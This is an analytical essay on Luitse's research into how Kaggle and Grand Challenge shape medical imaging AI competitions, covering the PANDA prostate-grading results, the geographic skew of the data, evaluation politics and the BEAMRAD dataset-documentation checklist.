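Luitse studies control over evaluation as well as control over tools. In an article on medical imaging competitions, she, Blanke and Poell examined who controls the tests that researchers use to judge medical models.

In a typical competition, a group of hospitals or universities publishes medical images that experts have labelled, and teams train models on them. The organisers keep other images hidden, and the competition platform scores each model on these and ranks the teams on a leaderboard. Successful teams gain prizes, publications and sometimes jobs, and later researchers often reuse the images as a standard test.

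Luitse and colleagues collected data on 118 competitions held between January 2017 and May 2022 on Google's Kaggle and Radboud's Grand Challenge. But their counts for each platform, 15 on Kaggle and 105 on Grand Challenge, add up to 120, which is the total in the conference version, *AI Competitions as Infrastructures* (Luitse, Blanke and Poell, 2023). The difference is too small to affect the findings.

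Luitse and colleagues also read the platforms' documentation and the competitions' rules, and gathered leaderboard records for 11,847 participants on Grand Challenge and 3,881 on Kaggle. The Kaggle records are a sample, because Kaggle limits how much data outsiders can download. The sample favours active users, whom they considered central to how models develop, and about 71% of the people in it appear on more than one leaderboard. This makes it better evidence about regular competitors than about the typical entrant.

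### What the platforms control

Running a competition on Kaggle typically cost between $85,000 and $200,000, including prizes. Grand Challenge charged at least €5,000, plus the cost of storage and computing on Amazon's cloud. If a competition went over its estimated budget, Grand Challenge could limit how many models each participant submitted.

Institutions that can't afford Kaggle's price can still hold competitions elsewhere, but without access to Kaggle's large pool of participants. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed 241 competitions from 2018 to 2023. Those on Kaggle had a median of 1,347 participants, while those at the main specialist conferences usually attracted fewer than 20 teams.

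Grand Challenge has more influence over what a competition is about. Its application form asked organisers to choose from fixed lists of tasks, image types and twenty body structures. The knee was the only part of the leg listed, so a group working on diabetic foot disease would have found no entry for feet. Luitse and colleagues argue that such forms steer research, but give no example of a proposal the platform rejected for this reason.

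Kaggle lets competition organisers define the task and offers them a standard list of metrics for scoring models. Organisers pay extra for a custom metric. The choice of metric matters because a single score can hide a serious weakness. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients from one group but only 45% of 100 patients from another, the leaderboard shows only its overall accuracy of 90%.

Organisers of Kaggle competitions can compare results between patient groups after a competition ends, so Luitse and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that Kaggle's focus on metrics leaves no room for this. However, organisers need to know which group each patient belongs to, and Reinke and colleagues found that only 30% of tasks reported even the patients' sex.

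The platforms also limit computing. Half of the Kaggle competitions required participants to work in Kaggle's programming environment, with a limit on running time. On Grand Challenge, participants either uploaded their answers or submitted the model for the platform to run, in which case the running time depended on the organisers' budget. Submitting answers was the usual method until 2021, according to Reinke and colleagues, but by 2023 three-quarters of tasks required the model or its code. Platform rules on computing therefore affect more competitions than they did for most of the period Luitse studied. Having the code also lets organisers check that a result is real.

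### Organisers and participants

Organisers choose the medical problem and supply the images. On Grand Challenge, 44% of competitions were about segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour in a scan. Researchers already favoured this task before the platforms became important. Luitse and colleagues cite an earlier review in which segmentation made up 70% of competitions before 2018. The platform's form may have reinforced this preference but can't have created it.

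Few organisers can collect enough images alone, so a research group without a partner to supply them may be unable to run a competition. The organisers of AIROGS, a competition on detecting the eye disease glaucoma, worked with EyePACS, which provides services for eye-screening programmes. EyePACS gave them about 113,000 photographs from some 60,000 patients at around 500 sites. The competition attracted 351 participants from 51 countries, and 15 teams submitted a final model.

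Most organisers were in the United States, Western Europe and China, and most of the images came from patients there. When organisers described their data as diverse, they usually meant it came from different scanners or had different resolutions. They seldom reported patients' race or gender.

On Grand Challenge, many participants were computer scientists and biomedical engineers attached to hospitals. Kaggle's participants more often worked alone or for technology companies, and typically called themselves data scientists. Luitse and colleagues worry that people without medical training will miss errors in the labels. The worry is reasonable, but their sample may exaggerate the shortage of specialists because it was less likely to include a radiologist who entered one competition in her own field than someone who competed regularly.

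Some companies use the rankings as advertising. H2O.ai, which makes machine-learning software, promotes the number of Kaggle "Grandmasters" on its staff, and the Japanese company Rist lets employees compete during working hours if their results are good enough. Luitse and colleagues fear this will leave less room for ordinary universities.

China and Taiwan had the most teams on Grand Challenge. Luitse and colleagues link this to large government AI programmes, but they infer the link from national strategies and don't trace the funding of particular teams.

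### The PANDA competition

In 2020 researchers from Radboud, the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden and Google Health held PANDA, a Kaggle competition on grading prostate cancer. Pathologists examine a thin slice of tissue and, if they find cancer, grade it from 1 to 5, with 5 the most aggressive. They often disagree, so a reliable model could be useful.

The organisers' paper, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), accounts for all 12,625 slides.

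| Use | Slides | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,616 | Netherlands and Sweden |
| Scoring during the competition | 393 | Netherlands and Sweden |
| Final ranking | 545 | Netherlands and Sweden |
| Outside test | 741 | United States |
| Outside test | 330 | Sweden |

Developers from 65 countries took part, but the slides came from three countries. American slides made up 6% of the total, and no team could train its models on them.

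The organisers scored the models with quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with expert pathologists. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The penalty for each error is the square of its size, so an error of two groups is penalised four times as heavily as an error of one. If healthy tissue counts as 0, mistaking it for group 1 cancer carries the same penalty as mistaking group 4 for group 5, although the first mistake could mean telling a patient he has cancer when he doesn't.

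Bulten and colleagues selected 15 teams for the outside tests. The teams' models scored an average of 0.931 on the slides used for the final ranking, 0.862 on the American slides and 0.868 on the new Swedish ones. The models' most common mistake in the outside tests was finding cancer in healthy slides. A typical model did this in 7% of the healthy slides from the final ranking, 16% of the healthy Swedish slides and 25% of the healthy American ones (about 63 of 254).

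On a smaller set of American slides, a typical general pathologist raised false alarms on 5% of healthy tissue, compared with 25% for a typical model. But the pathologists missed 7.3% of cancers on average, while the models missed 1.9%. Bulten and colleagues think the models raised false alarms partly because the new slides differed from the training slides, and partly because the teams set their models' thresholds using only European data.

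The results help explain why European and American slides can't represent slides from the rest of the world. Laboratories prepare and scan tissue differently, pathologists grade it differently, and hospitals see different mixtures of disease. Even within the training data, group 5 cancers made up 19% of the Dutch slides and 5% of the Swedish ones. No slides came from Asia, Africa or Latin America, so the tests couldn't show how the models would perform there.

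Luitse and colleagues criticise the claim that PANDA's data would help models generalise to "different patient populations across the world". The phrase comes from a review by Bhattacharya and colleagues, who did not organise PANDA. Bulten and colleagues were more careful, reporting successful generalisation across populations but noting that the countries involved were "predominantly white" and calling for tests in more diverse settings.

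*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) evaluated models that had learned to grade biopsies from Swedish and Norwegian slides, using biopsies from Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, that were digitised for the study. Other researchers can now check their own models against the 1,017 slides released with the study, the first open dataset of its kind from the Middle East.

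### A larger study of the same problem

Reinke and colleagues give the strongest support for what Luitse and colleagues found about data. Thirty observers coded the 241 competitions, which contained 458 tasks. 70% of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany, while South America supplied data for 1.3% and Africa for 1.0%. This direct count of where the data came from improves on the approach of Luitse and colleagues, who relied partly on where the organisers were based.

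The two studies aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same years and both include Kaggle and Grand Challenge. The Grand Challenge team also helped start the newer study, which makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as coming from people who don't understand competitions.

Segmentation was again the most common problem, at 39% of tasks. Reinke and colleagues point out that doctors rarely outline organs by hand in routine care, so its popularity probably reflects research habits more than medical need. MRI accounted for 35% of tasks, although older Americans in 2016 had about three times as many CT scans and more than three times as many ultrasound examinations as MRI scans. Competitions built around MRI are least relevant to health systems that can't afford many scanners.

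Reinke and colleagues also looked at licences, a form of control that Luitse and colleagues had not examined in detail. The organisers had made 81% of the datasets public. But among the 398 tasks with interpretable licensing information, 80% had some problem with licensing or access. For example, the website and the published paper sometimes gave different licences, so a researcher might be able to download a dataset without knowing whether she was allowed to use it.

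### The case for competitions

The Radiological Society of North America, which holds its competitions on Kaggle, described their benefits in *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* in August 2026. Errol Colak, a radiologist who has helped organise several of them, said they leave behind large international datasets and open code from the best teams. He also welcomed participants without a medical background because they bring new skills to problems they might otherwise never have worked on. Luitse and colleagues see these participants as a possible weakness. Both views could be right if outsiders are good at building models but specialists are still needed to check the labels.

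Felipe Kitamura, a neuroradiologist, was part of a Brazilian team that came third in a 2017 competition on estimating children's bone age. The competition's images came from the United States, so the team tested its model on patients at its own hospital in Brazil, and Kitamura reported favourable results. This is one team's account of its own model, but it shows that a model trained on data from one country can sometimes work in another.

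PANDA also supports the organisers' argument. One team passed a score of 0.90 within ten days, and Bulten and colleagues later reran the selected models and tested them on slides the developers had never seen. Few hospitals could have organised this much work on their own.

### Limited data and harm to patients

Luitse and colleagues show that many populations are missing from the competition data. This makes models more likely to perform poorly for those patients, but the researchers don't measure that performance. Nor does this evidence show that a competition has harmed a patient. For that to happen, a model would have to work worse for some patients, a hospital would have to use it, and a doctor would have to act on its mistakes.

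PANDA is evidence that performance can fall in new places, but not that ethnicity caused the fall. False alarms also rose on the new Swedish slides, even though these came from Stockholm, like much of the training data. Different laboratories had prepared and scanned the new slides, so technical differences may explain much of the fall.

There is even less evidence about what happens in hospitals. Reinke and colleagues didn't follow models after the competitions. *Systematic review of artificial intelligence competitions in radiology* (2025), which takes a favourable view of 26 competitions, found too little information to judge their clinical or commercial use. In the RSNA article, Ian Pan, a radiology resident who has won an RSNA competition, said there were "so many barriers to implementation". If few winning models reach patients, the direct harm and benefit are probably small so far.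 The datasets could still affect patients indirectly, since researchers use them to develop later models.

### Data bodies

The competitions study treats patients missing from the data mainly as a problem of representation. In her solo 2024 conference abstract on data bodies, Luitse asks how medical AI produces the categories it puts patients into. She argues that the rules for building and labelling datasets contain assumptions about illnesses and who counts as different.

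She draws on Annemarie Mol's idea of the "body multiple", that different medical practices produce different versions of the same body. She also uses Annalisa Pelizza and Wouter Van Rossem's concept of "scripts of alterity" (otherness), instructions that settle in advance which differences between people will matter.

AIROGS may illustrate this, though the example isn't from her abstract. Some of its test images were too poor to grade. A cataract can blur a photograph of the back of the eye, so a patient with one may be recorded in such a dataset as "ungradable". The label describes the quality of the photograph, but a screening programme could treat it as a fact about the patient and send everyone with that label through a different process. Adding more patients from more countries wouldn't remove the category.

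Here the concept adds to the usual idea of bias, which assumes a correct answer from which the data depart. The argument is so far conceptual. A researcher could test it by labelling the same images under two sets of instructions, training a model on each version and checking whether the models select different patients for treatment. Luitse has since extended the topic beyond datasets. She shared the announcement of a 2025 seminar at which she was to speak about how modelling and evaluation produce "otherness" in medicine.

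### The politics of evaluation

Luitse and Anna Schjøtt Hansen start their work together from the practical question of when a model is good enough. The answer depends on its use. Bulten and colleagues suggest that a model that sorts slides before a pathologist sees them should miss as few cancers as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A model that works alone would need to raise far fewer false alarms. The same test results could therefore justify one use and rule out the other, and someone has to decide which mistakes are acceptable.

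The two researchers and Blanke held a workshop on such decisions in November 2023, announced in the University of Amsterdam's *call for papers machine learning* (2023). In March 2024, Luitse's *CfP Topical Collection DISO* (2024) invited articles for their Digital Society collection. Luitse is mainly an editor and organiser of the collection, and its findings are the contributors' own.

The programme for *The politics of machine learning (ML) evaluation*, a 2026 roundtable convened by Luitse, included subjects well beyond medicine. It listed Benedetta Catanzariti on how people label emotions in data, Théophile Lenoir on measuring AI's environmental footprint and Louis Ravn on synthetic data. Claudia Aradau's topic is that pointing out an AI system's errors may not be an effective way to contest it, which would be a problem for much criticism of AI, including some of Luitse's.

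Schjøtt Hansen and Luitse (2024), in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation*, propose studying evaluation in three settings: large platforms such as Kaggle, the software through which methods spread, and the workplaces where people apply them. They illustrate the third with earlier research on a news recommendation system. Editors decided against using it because they wanted to protect the public interest, not solely because of poor accuracy.

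For this paper Luitse drew on fieldwork at a Dutch medical centre. Developers there told her that PyTorch, a widely used free toolkit for building neural networks, had requirements that affected how they built and tested their models. Her cloud study had no evidence from the people using the tools, and this small example begins to provide some.

### BEAMRAD

Luitse also helped develop BEAMRAD, a questionnaire for checking whether the makers of a medical dataset have documented it well enough for others to spot possible bias. Its 45 items cover topics such as where the data came from, which patients the makers excluded and who labelled the images. Luitse is the second of nine authors on the paper that introduced it.

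Galanty and colleagues used it to assess the documentation of 37 public datasets from 2019 to 2023: 15 of MRI scans, 5 of eye photographs and 17 of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The documentation was good on basic facts, with 34 datasets giving the place of collection, but poor on weaknesses. Only 5 gave enough information about missing data, 7 described their limitations and 4 quantified their main sources of error.

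All the image datasets came from Grand Challenge and appeared after experts had published reporting guidelines for imaging competitions. The heart datasets had no such guidelines, yet Galanty and colleagues found no significant difference in how thoroughly the two groups were documented. Guidelines alone seem to change little, so the researchers suggest that platforms such as Grand Challenge consider stricter rules for publishing datasets. Platforms would then be using the same power that Luitse, Blanke and Poell had criticised, since a platform that can decide which body parts appear on a form can also require organisers to describe their patients.

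A well-documented dataset can still be unfair. PANDA's organisers recorded the source of every group of slides, but all the training slides came from the Netherlands or Sweden. A completed questionnaire would help a hospital in another country see this problem before it relied on the data. Galanty and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether better documentation leads to better models.

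BEAMRAD has not become a standard either. The 2026 review *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established quality checklist for judging public imaging datasets as training material, and its researchers built their own from other guidelines.
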